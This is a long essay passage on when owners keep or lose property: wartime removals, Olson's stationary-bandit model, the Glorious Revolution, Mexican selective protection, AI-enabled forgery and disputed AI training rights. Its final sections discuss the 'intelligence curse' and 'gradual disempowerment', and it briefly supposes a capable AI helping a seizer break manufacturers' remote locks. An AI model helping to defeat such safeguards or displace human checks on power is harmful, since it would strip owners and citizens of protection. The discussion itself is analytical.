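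The removals did less lasting harm to East Germany than one might expect. Ritschl tentatively concluded in *An Exercise in Futility* that East Germany had about as much capital per worker as West Germany around 1950, because migration had also changed the number of workers. In *The roots of economic failure*, Ritschl and Vonyó (2014) found that dismantling alone can't explain why the East fell behind. They put more weight on the division of Germany, which left each half with an unbalanced set of industries. The split at Nexperia that began in 2025 did similar damage, although no machines were removed.

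A ruler who wants current output has to keep the workers fed and the engineers in their jobs, but doesn't need the owner. In June 1946, about 78 percent of voters in Saxony approved taking firms from Nazis and war criminals without compensation. Officials applied these labels broadly, and the plants kept operating under new owners.

### Whether a knowledge economy is harder to exploit

Steel and trucks mattered most to an occupier in 1943. Software, drugs and advanced chips depend more on what their makers know, and several scholars have argued that an occupier would get much less from an economy built on them. They argue that control requires censorship, which cuts off the information such an economy needs. Liberman replied that the same technologies make surveillance easier, and that people who don't grow their own food are easier to starve into working.

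Brooks accepts much of that reply and argues that knowledge economies would disappoint a conqueror even if nobody resisted. Highly skilled people are the most likely to leave. Those who stay are hard to supervise, because a manager can see whether a miner is digging but not whether a researcher is thinking about the work. Close supervision would probably also make researchers less inventive. Machines are much less useful without the people trained to operate and service them.

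Investors would hold back too. Innovation depends on people who will risk money for years, and they do so only if they trust the ruler to leave them the proceeds. The ruler must therefore make a credible commitment, which is a promise that people believe because the ruler would lose by breaking it or cannot break it. A foreign army can hardly make one, since nothing inside the conquered country constrains it. Companies also now spread production over many countries. A conqueror who captures a car transmission plant still needs engines and body panels from elsewhere, and the carmaker will soon look for another supplier.

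Brooks also disputes the evidence for the opposite view. Countries that fight hardest against an invasion often never fall, so studies of occupations leave them out. France gave in within six weeks and was fairly easy to exploit, but Britain might have been harder. The Soviet empire, the only one of the five cases from after 1945, looks like a poor investment. As late as 1988, a report put the Soviet subsidy to its Eastern European allies at $17 billion a year, a figure that shocked the Soviet premier.

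The selection problem seems serious to me only for claims about how often conquest would be profitable, because the cases of France and the Netherlands still show that it can be.

 

The case that knowledge economies resist exploitation rests on reasoning rather than observed cases, because no army has occupied a highly advanced economy since Brooks wrote in 1999. He grants that none of his arguments is decisive alone. Still, an occupier who wants chips would probably get less than one who wants coal. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, could remotely disable its machines in Taiwan if China invaded.

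### How an owner's bargaining power fades

A government can also take most of an asset's value without using an army or taking legal ownership. The economist Raymond Vernon, who described this process in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), called it the obsolescing bargain. Before a foreign company builds a mine, it can still go elsewhere, so the government offers good terms. Once the mine is built, the company can't move it, and the government can demand better terms for itself.

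Suppose a copper mine costs $1 billion to build, then sells $300 million of copper a year and costs $100 million a year to run. That leaves $200 million a year to divide between the company and the government. If the company needs a 10 percent return over 20 years, it must keep about $117 million a year, so before construction the government can ask for at most about $83 million a year. After construction, the company can't recover the $1 billion by leaving. It is better off staying as long as it keeps anything at all, so the government can push its share toward the full $200 million.

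Two other changes weaken the company. Generous terms that looked like fair pay for the risk of finding poor ore look like a giveaway after a rich strike. Local engineers also learn to run the mine, which makes it a better target for seizure under the third test. In Venezuela, foreign oil companies and the state split profits about equally from the late 1940s. The state then raised its share in steps and nationalized the industry in 1976.

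Governments have a reason to hold back if they want more investment or need the company's technology or customers. Stephen Kobrin found in a 1987 study that manufacturers' bargaining power did not generally fade in this way. A factory that depends on a steady supply of new designs from its parent company soon falls behind without them. The bargain is hardest on owners who spend all at once, in a place they can't leave, on technology that changes slowly. A data center has the first two features, but its chips become outdated quickly.

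### What families kept after losing their property

Human capital is a person's skills, education and knowledge, which they can use to earn income. A ruler can imprison a surgeon or ban her from practicing, but can't hand her skill to a supporter. Three studies have followed families for generations after they lost property, and the descendants did well in all three.

After the Second World War, the Soviet Union took Poland's eastern borderlands, the Kresy, and most of the Poles who had to leave settled in land that Poland had gained from Germany. *Forced Migration and Human Capital* (Becker, Grosfeld and colleagues, 2018) combined old censuses with a new survey that covered people's family origins. About 11 percent of respondents had ancestors from the Kresy, according to the Joint Data Center's *Forced Migration and Human Capital*.

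Before the war, people in the Kresy were no better educated than other Poles. Their descendants now have about one more year of schooling on average, mainly because more of them finish secondary school or go further. The displaced families shared a language, religion and ethnicity with their new neighbors, which makes this comparison easier to interpret than many involving refugees. The gap has lasted three generations, and it remained when Becker and colleagues looked only at families from near the Kresy border and compared people whose families had settled in the same places. The survey suggests that displaced families came to care less about possessions and more about education, which they could take with them if they had to move again.

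Before the American Civil War, enslaved people made up nearly half of the wealth that white Southerners claimed to own. *The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock* (Ager, Boustan and Eriksson, 2021) links census records across generations to compare white Southern households that were equally rich in 1860 but held different amounts of their wealth in slaves. Those with more wealth in slaves had lost substantially more by 1870. Their sons had almost caught up by 1900, and their grandsons had caught up completely by 1940.

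"Caught up" here means matching the descendants of equally rich families that had owned fewer slaves. Those families had also lived through a ruinous war, so the result doesn't show that anyone regained their 1860 fortune. The census stopped recording total wealth after 1870, so the economists judged the sons mainly by their occupations and similar signs of status.

China is the harshest test, because its revolutionaries attacked education and family status as well as property. *Persistence Despite Revolutions* (Alesina et al., 2020) traces the families of the pre-revolution elite through archival records, censuses and household surveys. The revolutions narrowed the gaps between these families and others for a generation, but the grandchildren of the old elite now earn about 16 percent more than other people and have about 11 percent more years of schooling.

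### Skill, networks or family values

The three studies point to different explanations. In Poland, the evidence favors values, since the families had no educational lead to pass on and developed one only after they moved. In the American South, Ager, Boustan and Eriksson found more support for networks. Sons of slaveholders married into other prominent families, whose connections could help with jobs and credit, while inherited skill and a talent for business seemed less important. In China, Alesina and colleagues found signs of both values and networks. Parents passed on knowledge and attitudes, and ties among relatives survived the revolutions.

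Circumstances explain part of the difference. Former slaveholders kept their land and stayed among the same neighbors, while the freed people received almost no land. White Southerners also took back control of the state governments in the 1870s, and networks are very useful when the people in them hold power. A family moved across Poland had fewer old connections to use, and a diploma was the best substitute.

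All three studies also leave out the families that fared worst. A survey in China can't include the families of landlords who died without children, and it misses those who fled abroad. The findings describe families that survived and stayed, so they overstate what an owner facing a revolution should expect, and 16 percent more income does not make up for the loss of an estate.

Every explanation also depends on an economy that rewarded what the families still had. Polish graduates found employers who wanted them. In China, a family's respect for schooling had been a liability during the Cultural Revolution, but it could help the family earn money again after the country reopened competitive university entrance in 1977 and then allowed private business.

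### What automation would change for the seizer

By 1943 half of France's workforce was working for the German war effort, according to Scherner and White. Germany needed those workers and had to give them something in return for their cooperation, even if it was only food. Labor-replacing AI could remove that need. A ruler who seized a factory could run it with robots and AI systems even if the old engineers had fled, gone on strike or hidden the manuals. Research would also be easier to supervise if AI did it, at least if the ruler could trust the AI.

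This would weaken the best protection that complex assets have had. A precision factory would become more like farmland, which almost anybody can work. AI would also help the occupier govern, since it can read messages and watch cameras, work that once required police. However much a state would still need its own citizens, an occupier has even less reason to keep a conquered population content.

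The seizer would still depend on suppliers. Robots need spare parts, AI needs chips and electricity, and factories need materials. Nexperia's Chinese plants suffered when European wafers stopped coming. Manufacturers can also build in remote locks like the one on the stolen harvesters. Owners may therefore rely less on a loyal workforce and more on distant companies that can withhold parts or switch machines off. But those companies have their own interests, and a capable AI might help a seizer break the locks or find substitute parts.

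AI models themselves do badly on the fourth test. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and they largely determine what it can do. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about one terabyte, which fits on a drive sold in shops. In early 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA models. Within about a week somebody had posted them online, and Meta could no longer decide who used the models, though it still had them.

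A captured engineer can run one plant at a time, while copies of a stolen model could run every plant a conqueror holds, if there are enough chips. Stealing one model file could therefore make many other assets more valuable to seize. But the file loses value as better models appear, and a thief without enough computing power can make only limited use of it.

### What it would change for skills

For most people, skill has also served as insurance against losing property. An engineer could lose her house and savings in a revolution, but she could often earn a living again somewhere else. If she could earn $80,000 a year for another 25 years, those earnings would be worth about $1.4 million today at a 3 percent discount rate, probably more than the house. If AI pushed the pay for her work down to $20,000 a year, they would be worth about $350,000. She would lose about $1 million in future earnings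 without anyone confiscating it, and no court could restore it.

Skill worked as insurance because the events that destroyed property often left people's skills intact. If the same advance in AI both unsettled governments and cut wages, a family could lose its savings and its earning power at the same time. Putting more into education, as the Polish families did, would then offer much less protection. Networks might hold their value better, particularly connections to people who control AI systems or public money. This is a guess based on the Southern case, where connections seem to have mattered more than ability.

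Economists have a serious argument that human work will keep some value. Under the principle of comparative advantage, people can gain from trading even with someone who does everything better, because that person's time is limited. If AI systems can earn more by designing drugs than by keeping accounts, a human accountant may still find work. Some people will also want a human teacher, priest or musician, and the law may keep requiring a human judge.

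How much such work would pay is much less certain. In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo models an economy in which computers can do all valuable work. Wages in this model settle above zero, at the value of the computing power needed to do the same job. If a dollar's worth of computing can replace an hour of bookkeeping, employers have little reason to pay a bookkeeper more than a dollar for that hour. Labor's share of income approaches zero as computing power grows, even though people can still find work. Comparative advantage guarantees that some trade is worthwhile, but the resulting wage may not cover food and rent.

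The preference for human services could keep some wages much higher than this model implies, but it would help displaced people only if they had the right skills. A nurse who speaks the local language might find work quickly after fleeing. A tax accountant would have a harder time, because software could do the work and much of an accountant's knowledge applies only in the country they fled.

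## How to judge the institutions that protect a claim

A government with police and soldiers could take almost any asset in its territory, yet in most years leaves most owners alone. It may expect to collect more by taxing an asset than by seizing it. A court, a legislature or an armed rival may be able to stop it. Many officials also think it is wrong to take property without a good reason. These restraints fail under different conditions, so anyone judging a holding needs to know which ones protect it.

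### Why a thief might prefer to tax

In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), the economist Mancur Olson traced his theory of rulers to a book about China in the 1920s, when warlords controlled much of the country. The warlords taxed heavily and pocketed much of the money. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, also used his army to suppress bandits, and most people in his territory apparently preferred him to the bandits.

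Olson distinguished between roving bandits and a stationary bandit, such as a warlord who robs the same people every year. Roving bandits take what they find and leave, so their victims stop producing anything worth stealing. A stationary bandit does better by taking only part of his victims' income, keeping other thieves away, and even building a road if it raises his tax receipts by more than it costs. He will still raise taxes until a higher rate would shrink the economy enough to reduce his revenue. An owner under such a ruler may keep an asset but lose most of its income to taxes.

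A ruler refrains from seizing property only if he expects to still be in power next year. If he cares only about the coming year, he gains by seizing any asset worth more than the tax it will yield in that time. Olson thought this gave subjects a sincere reason to wish their king a long life. It also helped him explain why hereditary succession lasted so long despite being a poor way to find talent. A king who expects his son to inherit the tax revenue has a reason to leave his subjects' assets intact.

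### A model of the ruler's choice

A small model makes the comparison explicit. It is only an illustration with invented numbers, and Olson did not write it in this form.

Suppose an asset produces output worth Y each year, and the ruler takes a share t of it in tax. The weight the ruler puts on next year, compared with this year, is d. If d is 0.9, a dollar next year counts as 90 cents today, and a dollar the year after counts as 81 cents. Adding up this year and all later years gives the value of respecting the owner's property:

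Respect = tY / (1 − d)

If the ruler seizes the asset, he gets one-time loot worth K. A share f of the output continues afterward, and he keeps all of it. He also pays a one-time cost C to overcome resistance:

Seize = K + fY / (1 − d) − C

Suppose output is 100 a year, the tax share is 0.3, the loot is 100, the share of output that continues is 0.1, and the cost of resistance is zero. The result then depends on how much the ruler cares about the future.

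| Weight on next year (d) | Value of respecting property | Value of seizing it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 300 | 200 |
| 0.8 | 150 | 150 |
| 0.6 | 75 | 125 |

The asset, the tax rate and the law are the same in every row. The weight d combines the ruler's patience with his chance of staying in power. If he values a guaranteed dollar next year at 95 cents today and has a 95 percent chance of surviving the year in office, d is about 0.9. If that chance falls to 63 percent, d falls to about 0.6, and he gains by seizing an asset he would have left alone the year before.

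Resistance can reverse this. With d at 0.6 and a cost of resistance of 60, seizure is worth 65, less than the 75 from taxing. The share of output that continues after a seizure, f, matters even more. If f were 0.3, the ruler would collect as much each year after a seizure as before it, and would also keep what he seized. Without resistance, he would then gain by seizing however patient he was. Automation could change f, C and t.

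The model leaves out the effect of a seizure on other assets. A ruler who seizes one mine may frighten the owners of the rest, who then invest less and pay less tax. If C includes those lost taxes, seizure is less attractive, especially in a country that still needs new investment.

A more basic objection is that many rulers don't maximize revenue. Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006), a blog post by an economist, makes this point against Olson, citing Stalin and Mao. Olson himself wrote that rulers' pursuit of military power, prestige and territory costs their subjects more than the rulers' palaces do. A ruler who wants to ruin a rival or please his supporters will count that as part of the loot, K. But outsiders can't measure K when it includes such motives, and one could explain any seizure after the fact by choosing K freely. The model is more useful for identifying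 which facts to look for than for predicting what a particular ruler will do.

### Promises that a ruler can't easily break

A ruler who wants loans or investment will promise not to seize them later. Olson argued that nobody can fully believe such a promise from an absolute ruler, because the ruler can overrule any judge who tries to enforce it. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) describes two ways a ruler can make the credible commitment that investors need. The ruler can build a record of keeping promises, or accept rules that do not allow breaking them.

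They thought a good record was rarely enough. Early modern states were often at war, wars kept getting more expensive, and a king who might lose his throne cared little about his credit ten years later. In the model's terms, d falls just when the ruler most needs money. Kings also broke promises once they had someone else to borrow from. Edward I of England confiscated the wealth of the country's Jews in the late 13th century, after Italian merchants began operating on a larger scale.

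England's Stuart kings treated their lenders badly for decades. In 1617 James I borrowed almost £100,000 in London for one year at 10 percent. When the year was up he paid the interest but refused to repay the loan. The Crown then paid no interest for several years, cut the rate to 8 percent on its own authority, and repaid the lenders only in 1628. In 1672 Charles II stopped payment on more than £1 million of debt.

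In the Glorious Revolution of 1688, James II lost the throne to William of Orange and his wife Mary, who had to govern with Parliament. North and Weingast argue that this made lenders safer because several parties could now block a default. The Crown had to propose any spending and Parliament had to approve it. The Crown could no longer dismiss judges at will. Parliament set aside new taxes to pay the interest on each long-term loan. In 1694 the government's lenders formed the Bank of England, which handled the government's loan accounts, so a government that defaulted on old loans would have had trouble using new ones. Wealthy people also had representatives in Parliament, and their side had already removed two kings.

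The government's debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, or from under 3 percent of national income to about 40 percent. The government paid 14 percent interest on its first long-term loans in the early 1690s, between 6 and 8 percent by the end of the decade, and 3 percent in the 1730s. North and Weingast reasoned that lenders would not have lent so much more at lower rates unless they trusted the new arrangement.

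### What interest rates can and can't show

Later research has weakened the evidence from interest rates. Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional reforms, financial development and sovereign debt Britain 1690-1790*, found that British rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after 1688, partly because of wars. British rates also moved with Dutch rates, and were no lower than those in European countries where owners had weaker protection.

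Interest rates in London had also been falling before the revolution. Sussman (2022), in *Financial Developments in London in the Seventeenth Century*, used the account books of the Corporation of London, which governed the city, to show that the Corporation's borrowing rates fell by 3.5 percentage points during the century, much as rates did elsewhere in Europe. Around 1680 the Corporation could borrow at 4 percent because its lenders thought they were safe, but in 1683 it stopped paying interest on its unsecured debt.

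English landowners seem to have been fairly secure even before the Glorious Revolution of 1688. Koyama (2026), in *Political and Institutional Development in England*, cites the economic historian Gregory Clark's finding that returns on English farmland stayed stable through both the Civil War and 1688. By contrast, rents in Zeeland, in the Netherlands, fluctuated in wartime. Koyama argues that the revolution mattered less for property than for producing a solid coalition of elites who roughly agreed on religion, foreign policy and the powers of the Crown.

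The Glorious Revolution also produced few new rules. Pincus and Robinson, in *What Really Happened During the Glorious Revolution?*, note that the Declaration of Rights of 1689 asked only for "frequent" parliaments, although a 14th-century statute had already called for one every year. Parliament's practice changed much more than the written rules. It has met every year since 1689, and in the following decades its sessions lasted almost twice as long as before and passed more than twice as many laws. The political scientist Gary Cox, in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* (2012), argues that constitutional reform was important, but he points to different reforms from those North and Weingast chose.

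North and Weingast's argument holds up best for government debt. Interest rates may have been slow to fall, but lenders supplied far more money than the Stuarts had ever raised, partly because higher taxes paid the interest. The argument is weak for private land, which had not been in much danger. The slow fall in rates may be the most important finding for an owner today, because even a reform that works may take decades to earn investors' trust, and an upheaval caused by AI might not leave that much time.

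A strong parliament can also take property itself. In the 18th century, Britain's Parliament began to phase out courts and offices that families had owned and passed on to their heirs. Olson argues that a ruling majority would still take less than a king. Suppose the tax rate that raises the most revenue is one-third. At that rate, the last dollar of tax shrinks the economy by three dollars. A king loses a third of that, or one dollar, in other taxes, so he breaks even. A majority that also earns a third of the country's income in the market loses a second dollar, so it prefers a lower rate, but only as long as it has that market income.

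### Protection from the state and enforcement of contracts

Owners also need protection from other private parties, such as a tenant who stops paying rent. In *Unbundling Institutions*, Acemoglu and Johnson (2005) tried to measure which kind of protection does more for a country's prosperity. They distinguished "property rights institutions," which restrain the government and powerful elites, from "contracting institutions," which help private parties enforce agreements with each other. Contract enforcement varies widely between countries. According to World Bank figures they quote, enforcing a simple commercial debt took 495 days in the Dominican Republic and cost more than four times the average annual income, compared with 50 days and less than 12 percent of average annual income in New Zealand.

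Rich countries can afford better courts, so a simple comparison of countries can't separate the effects of institutions from the effects of wealth. Acemoglu and Johnson looked at former European colonies and used only the differences in institutions that colonial history could predict. Colonies that received English law have simpler procedures for collecting debts today than those that received French law. Places where fewer European settlers died of disease tend to have stronger limits on their rulers, because Europeans were more likely to settle there and less likely to set up a government designed to extract wealth.

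In a comparison of 51 countries, an improvement of one standard deviation (a measure of how widely countries typically differ) in the limits on rulers raised income per person by 1.9 standard deviations. Contract enforcement had no detectable effect on income, investment or private credit once those limits were taken into account, although countries with worse enforcement did have smaller stock markets.

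People may be able to work around slow courts. A lender, for example, can charge more interest, demand collateral, or lend only to borrowers with a reputation to lose. But nobody can write a contract that prevents a government from seizing the collateral, because the government decides which contracts to enforce.

The exact size of the effect is uncertain. Critics have questioned the records of settlers' deaths, and settlers brought schooling and skills that could have raised incomes in other ways. *Further Unbundling Institutions* (Braunfels, 2016), a later study of former colonies, separated political limits on elites from the protection of property. It found a strong effect from political limits, some evidence of an effect from property protection, and no evidence of one from contract enforcement. These findings concern national income, so they don't show how likely an owner is to keep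 a particular asset.

For financial wealth, the exception about stock markets may matter more than the main result. A farmer can get around slow courts by dealing with neighbors, but a shareholder depends on a broker, a depository and a company's managers, and has no personal relationship with them to fall back on. Someone whose savings are all in shares therefore needs both kinds of institution to work.

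### How some Mexican owners stayed safe

A few owners have done well where both the courts and the government were unreliable. In *The Politics of Property Rights* (2003), Stephen Haber, Armando Razo and Noel Maurer studied Mexico from 1876 to 1929. Porfirio Díaz ruled as a dictator for most of the period up to 1911. Revolution and civil war followed, and armed rivals overthrew or killed several presidents. Mexico's oil output still rose more than tenfold between 1911 and 1921, and many factories recovered soon after the worst fighting ended.

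Haber, Razo and Maurer explain this by selective protection. A government that can't credibly promise to protect all owners may still be able to make that promise to a few, if powerful people share in those owners' profits. Under Díaz, the directors of the largest bank included senior politicians and the treasury secretary's brother. If Díaz had robbed the bank, he would have taken income from people he needed. Generals and union leaders later protected some industries in a similar way. In the model, such partners increase the resistance a government would face if it seized one asset, but leave other assets exposed.

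This kind of security requires the government to keep competitors out so that the favored firms earn enough to share, and customers pay higher prices as a result. Protection can also end when the partners lose their influence or the government becomes desperate. During Mexico's civil war, Venustiano Carranza's government drained the banks' reserves, and in 1938 the country nationalized its foreign oil companies. Before that, the oil companies had been lucky that their wells were near the Gulf coast, away from much of the fighting, and that tankers could carry the oil straight abroad.

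Mexico's experience shows that political disorder alone is a poor measure of the danger to a holding. This is less reassuring for ordinary savers, who have no general or minister to share profits with.

### When evidence of ownership is easy to forge

Every protection discussed so far works only if owners can find out what they own and prove it. Some writers on AI argue that owners could lose this ability. AI has made convincing fake documents, voices and videos easy to make, so an owner might not notice a theft, and a court might not know whom to believe.

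In an extreme version of the argument, malicious software controls everything an investor sees online. The trading app shows their shares as worthless, invented news stories explain why, and an AI voice answers when they call the police. In a subtler version, the controlling owners of a company could sell it cheaply to another firm in which they hold a stake, or pay themselves large salaries in place of dividends. They could use AI to make these transactions too complicated for small shareholders to challenge in time.

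The extreme version would be hard to keep up against many people, because a victim can ask a colleague or walk into a bank branch. Property systems also worked for centuries when a skilled forger could fake almost any letter, because people relied on witnesses, seals, public registers and institutions that would lose their business if nobody believed them. A land registry needs to protect its own list and check who is asking to change it, which it can do without judging whether a video is real.

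AI causes the most trouble at that check. Suppose a thief breaks into a broker's system and adds shares that don't exist. The broker's total no longer matches the depository's, and someone should notice. If the thief instead imitates a customer's voice and orders a transfer, all the totals still match. An innocent buyer may be able to keep the shares, so the customer has to go to the broker and deny having given the order. Fraudsters already sell vacant land by posing as its owners.

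Registries and brokers can require waiting periods, send warnings by several routes or ask people to appear in person, although these steps also slow honest sales. Digital signatures help as long as nobody steals the key or breaks the mathematics behind them. Small owners could also use AI to read a long merger agreement that no lawyer they can afford would have time for. In a listed company, large funds often hold the same shares as small owners and have the money to sue.

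The danger therefore seems smallest for registered land and widely held shares in countries with careful record keepers. It is greater for assets with only one record that few people watch, such as a minority stake in a private company.

### When a new use reopens the question of who owns something

Ownership can also become uncertain without any fraud. In *Generalized Disruption*, Beraja and Yuchtman (2025) argue that AI makes some things valuable before the law has clearly decided who owns them. Their main example is the text and images that AI companies copied from the internet to train their models. In 2023 The New York Times sued OpenAI, and Getty Images sued Stability AI, which makes an image generator. OpenAI replied that "fair use," an exception in US copyright law, covers training on publicly available material.

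Similar disputes could arise over genetic data that customers gave to testing companies, the low airspace that delivery drones need, and sidewalk space for delivery robots. Some other examples, such as rights to recordings of birdsong, are more speculative.

Existing owners can gain as well as lose from such disputes. In June 2025 a federal judge in California ruled that Anthropic could train its models on books it had bought but had no right to keep a library of pirated ones. The company then agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book. AI companies also want protection. Beraja and Yuchtman note that OpenAI and Microsoft have tried to stop rivals from training models on the output of OpenAI's models without permission.

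Courts and legislators dealt with this kind of problem when airplanes raised the question of whether landowners owned the sky above their fields. In 1946 the US Supreme Court decided that they did not own all of it, but it sided with a farmer whose chickens had died in panic under low-flying military aircraft. Beraja and Yuchtman suggest clearer fair-use rules for online material, public collections of genetic data with strong privacy protection, and zoning or auctions for airspace. They also expect political conflict, because so much money depends on how these rights are defined.

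For most assets, the uncertainty affects only a new source of income. A newspaper that loses its case over AI training still owns its name and its building. But an investor who paid a high price for shares in a publisher or an AI company, expecting it to win such a case, faces a risk that the share register doesn't show.

### What to look for

Public records and news reports can answer many of these questions. For a large holding, it is worth asking a local lawyer about the rest.

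- Who could take the asset, and how long do they expect to stay in power? A disputed succession, a recent coup or a war that threatens the regime should raise the estimate of risk.
- How much does the government collect from the asset each year, and how much could it get by seizing it now? Cash and gold will tempt a desperate government more than a factory it can't run.
- Who could block a seizure, and when did they last block something the government badly wanted? A constitution is weak evidence without such cases.
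- When owners win in court against the government, does it pay them?
- What did the government do to lenders and owners in its last war or financial crisis?
- Does the protection cover everyone who owns this kind of asset? If it depends on friends in office, what happens when they leave?
- How long does it take to collect an ordinary debt through the courts? This matters most for shares, loans and other assets that someone else manages.
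- If the owner lost their phone and all their online accounts, how would they prove what they own, and who would have to believe them?
- How much of the asset's price depends on a use whose legality is still in dispute?

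## Whether automation weakens a state's reasons to respect property

Rudolf Laine, a writer on AI, argues that modern states treat their people well partly because they need them. An industrial country becomes rich and strong through skilled workers, inventive companies and customers with money to spend, so competing governments have had a reason to build schools and leave people fairly free. Workers could also make demands, because a strike in an important industry or unrest in the army might bring down a government. If AI did nearly all the work and much of the fighting, a government could gain more by spending on chips and power stations than on people.

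Laine and Luke Drago developed the argument in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). The term means that governments and companies that get their income from AI would lose their incentive to invest in people. They adapted it from the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with more varied economies. They include courts that protect property, along with schools and roads, among the things governments provide because productive citizens pay more tax. If Laine and Drago are right, a government pays for secure ownership because it expects a return, and its return from most owners would shrink.

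Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make a broader version of the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They think people could gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state, without any AI system rebelling, because an institution that replaces people with AI has less reason to serve them. They describe three ways states now depend on citizens. Governments need taxes on people's work. They need soldiers and police, who can refuse orders and whose families live among everyone else. They also need officials and judges, who use discretion when they apply the law.

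Property owners have some protection because a state needs people to carry out its orders. An eviction campaign needs police officers willing to evict people, and a confiscation law needs clerks and judges willing to apply it. AI systems that reliably followed orders would remove those obstacles. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that elections might continue while politicians rely on AI to draft laws and even to find out what the law is. They also think people could stay rich in absolute terms for a long time while losing their influence.

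These arguments are about incentives, and nobody has yet observed a state that runs without its people's work. Habits and beliefs can also preserve institutions long after the original incentive has gone. Laine and Drago accept this for the short run but expect incentives to determine the outcome eventually. In one of their examples, from ancient warfare, bronze was scarce, so a small elite with bronze weapons and chariots dominated the battlefield. Iron later allowed rulers to arm much larger armies, and power and wealth became more evenly spread. The example is suggestive, although many other things changed over those centuries.

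### The ruler's choice when machines do the work

In the seizure model, a ruler valued next year's dollar at 90 cents, and an asset produced 100 a year. The ruler gained 300 by taxing the asset at 30 percent but only 200 by seizing it, because its output fell to a tenth after a seizure.

Now suppose that automation lets 80 percent of output continue, because robots do not flee or go on strike. Taxing is still worth 300, but seizing is worth 900, from the 100 of loot plus 80 a year. Resistance would deter the ruler only if it cost him more than 600.

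| Case | Value of taxing | Value of seizing, before resistance | Cost of resistance needed to deter him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation: 10% of output continues | 300 | 200 | None |
| After automation: 80% continues | 300 | 900 | 600 |
| After automation, with the tax share at 60% | 600 | 900 | 300 |
| After automation, with next year's dollar worth 95 cents | 600 | 1,700 | 1,100 |
| After automation, with next year's dollar worth 60 cents | 75 | 300 | 225 |

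AI could make taxes easier to collect, which would help owners keep their title. Kulveit and colleagues expect that a state run largely by AI might have less petty corruption and more revenue. In the model, raising the tax share from 30 to 60 percent halves the resistance needed to deter a seizure. At 90 percent, the ruler would gain nothing by seizing the asset, but the owner would keep only a tenth of the output and so would have lost most of the asset's value.

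If AI made rulers more secure in office, the model implies that they would have more reason to seize property. After automation, the ruler gets 80 a year from a seized asset and 30 from a taxed one, so the more he cares about the future, the more he gains by seizing. Olson's stationary bandit, by contrast, behaved better when he expected to stay. It is also unclear whether AI would make rulers more secure, because it could help people plotting a coup as well as the government they want to remove.

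Resistance may also become less of a constraint on the state. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state with advanced AI might predict protests and stop them before they put any pressure on it. This would benefit owners in one way, which gets little attention in the literature on disempowerment. The worst losses in Russia and China followed revolutions, and a government that can prevent revolutions also protects property from revolutionaries, though the government itself would then be the main danger to owners.

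A seizure could still be expensive if it frightened other owners. Suppose the ruler also taxes nine similar assets, worth 300 each to him in taxes, or 2,700 in total. If seizing the tenth made the other owners cut back enough to reduce those taxes by about 22 percent, he would lose the 600 he had gained. This risk protects owners most while the state needs private investors to build the next round of factories and data centers. It protects them less if the state can build these itself, or if it seizes all ten assets at once.

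The figure of 80 percent is an assumption, and it is probably too high for any factory that depends on foreign chips or parts.

### Oil as a test

Some governments already need little from most of their citizens. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government gets most of its income from something like oil, which a few workers can produce with a lot of equipment. In *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, Ross (2013) reviewed the research and found robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer and increases some kinds of corruption.

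The usual explanation is that a ruler with money that does not come from taxpayers keeps taxes low and public spending high, so fewer people demand a say in government. He also pays the armed forces well, and they suppress those who still do.

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, challenged this view. Countries with oil may differ from others in ways that would have produced dictators even without it, and a dictator short of money may pump more oil. Haber and Menaldo therefore used data from 1800 to 2006 to track how democracy changed within each country as its resource income changed. They found no systematic tendency for resources to block democracy. They judged that 45 of 53 countries that relied heavily on resources had benefited or been unaffected.

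Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed the same data and concluded that Haber and Menaldo were right about the years before the 1970s and wrong about the years since. No country produced a significant amount of oil before 1918. Until the late 1960s, a handful of Western companies kept most of the profits from oil produced elsewhere. Governments then nationalized the industry or rewrote the contracts, and the money began to reach rulers.

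From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without significant oil democratized at more than twice the rate of oil producers and five times the rate of the larger producers. Andersen and Ross also objected to the count of 53 countries. Many of the 53 had become more democratic, but countries without oil had made much more progress over the same period.

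Their account seems more convincing to me because the gap opened when governments started to receive the money. But the timing is not conclusive, because the end of communism also produced many new democracies around 1990, and most of them had little oil.

More evidence comes from *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022), which followed 36 countries after their oil output peaked. Ten years after the peak, 33 had become more democratic. After 15 years, their scores on a democracy index had risen by about 9 percentage points relative to the trend among oil producers, and by about 13 points where the peak came after 1980. Government revenue fell by around 10 percent of GDP over the first ten years, and protests and competitive elections increased. These countries still remained much less democratic than countries without oil.

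### What oil can and can't say about AI

The change in the 1970s suggests that it matters who receives the income from AI. If the profits go to private or foreign companies, a government may still depend on its own taxpayers. Laine and Drago expect governments to tax AI companies more heavily as they grow, and propose tracking this through the share of government revenue that comes from company taxes. That share was 11.5 percent in the average rich country in 2022. Oil supplies about 30 percent of government revenue in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. A government that got a similar share of its revenue from AI companies would need its other taxpayers much less.

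*Sources of Revenue and Government Performance* (Martínez 2016) compared money that Colombian towns raised themselves with royalties they received from oil. Updates to land records had raised some towns' property tax revenue for reasons unrelated to the quality of their government. The study found a positive link between taxation and the quality of local government, possibly because people pay more attention to how governments use money they paid in taxes. If so, a state that stopped needing property owners' taxes might also face less scrutiny from them.

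The analogy with oil has weaknesses in both directions. Oil states still need people to serve in the army, run the ministries and keep the wells working, and they know the oil will run out. An automated state would have fewer such reasons to look after its people, so the analogy may understate the danger. On the other hand, most of the research is about whether dictatorships become democracies, while an owner in a rich democracy wants to know whether democracy would survive there.

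The research also measures democracy rather than the security of property, and a government that ignores voters may still protect investors whose money it wants.

### Countries that used the money well

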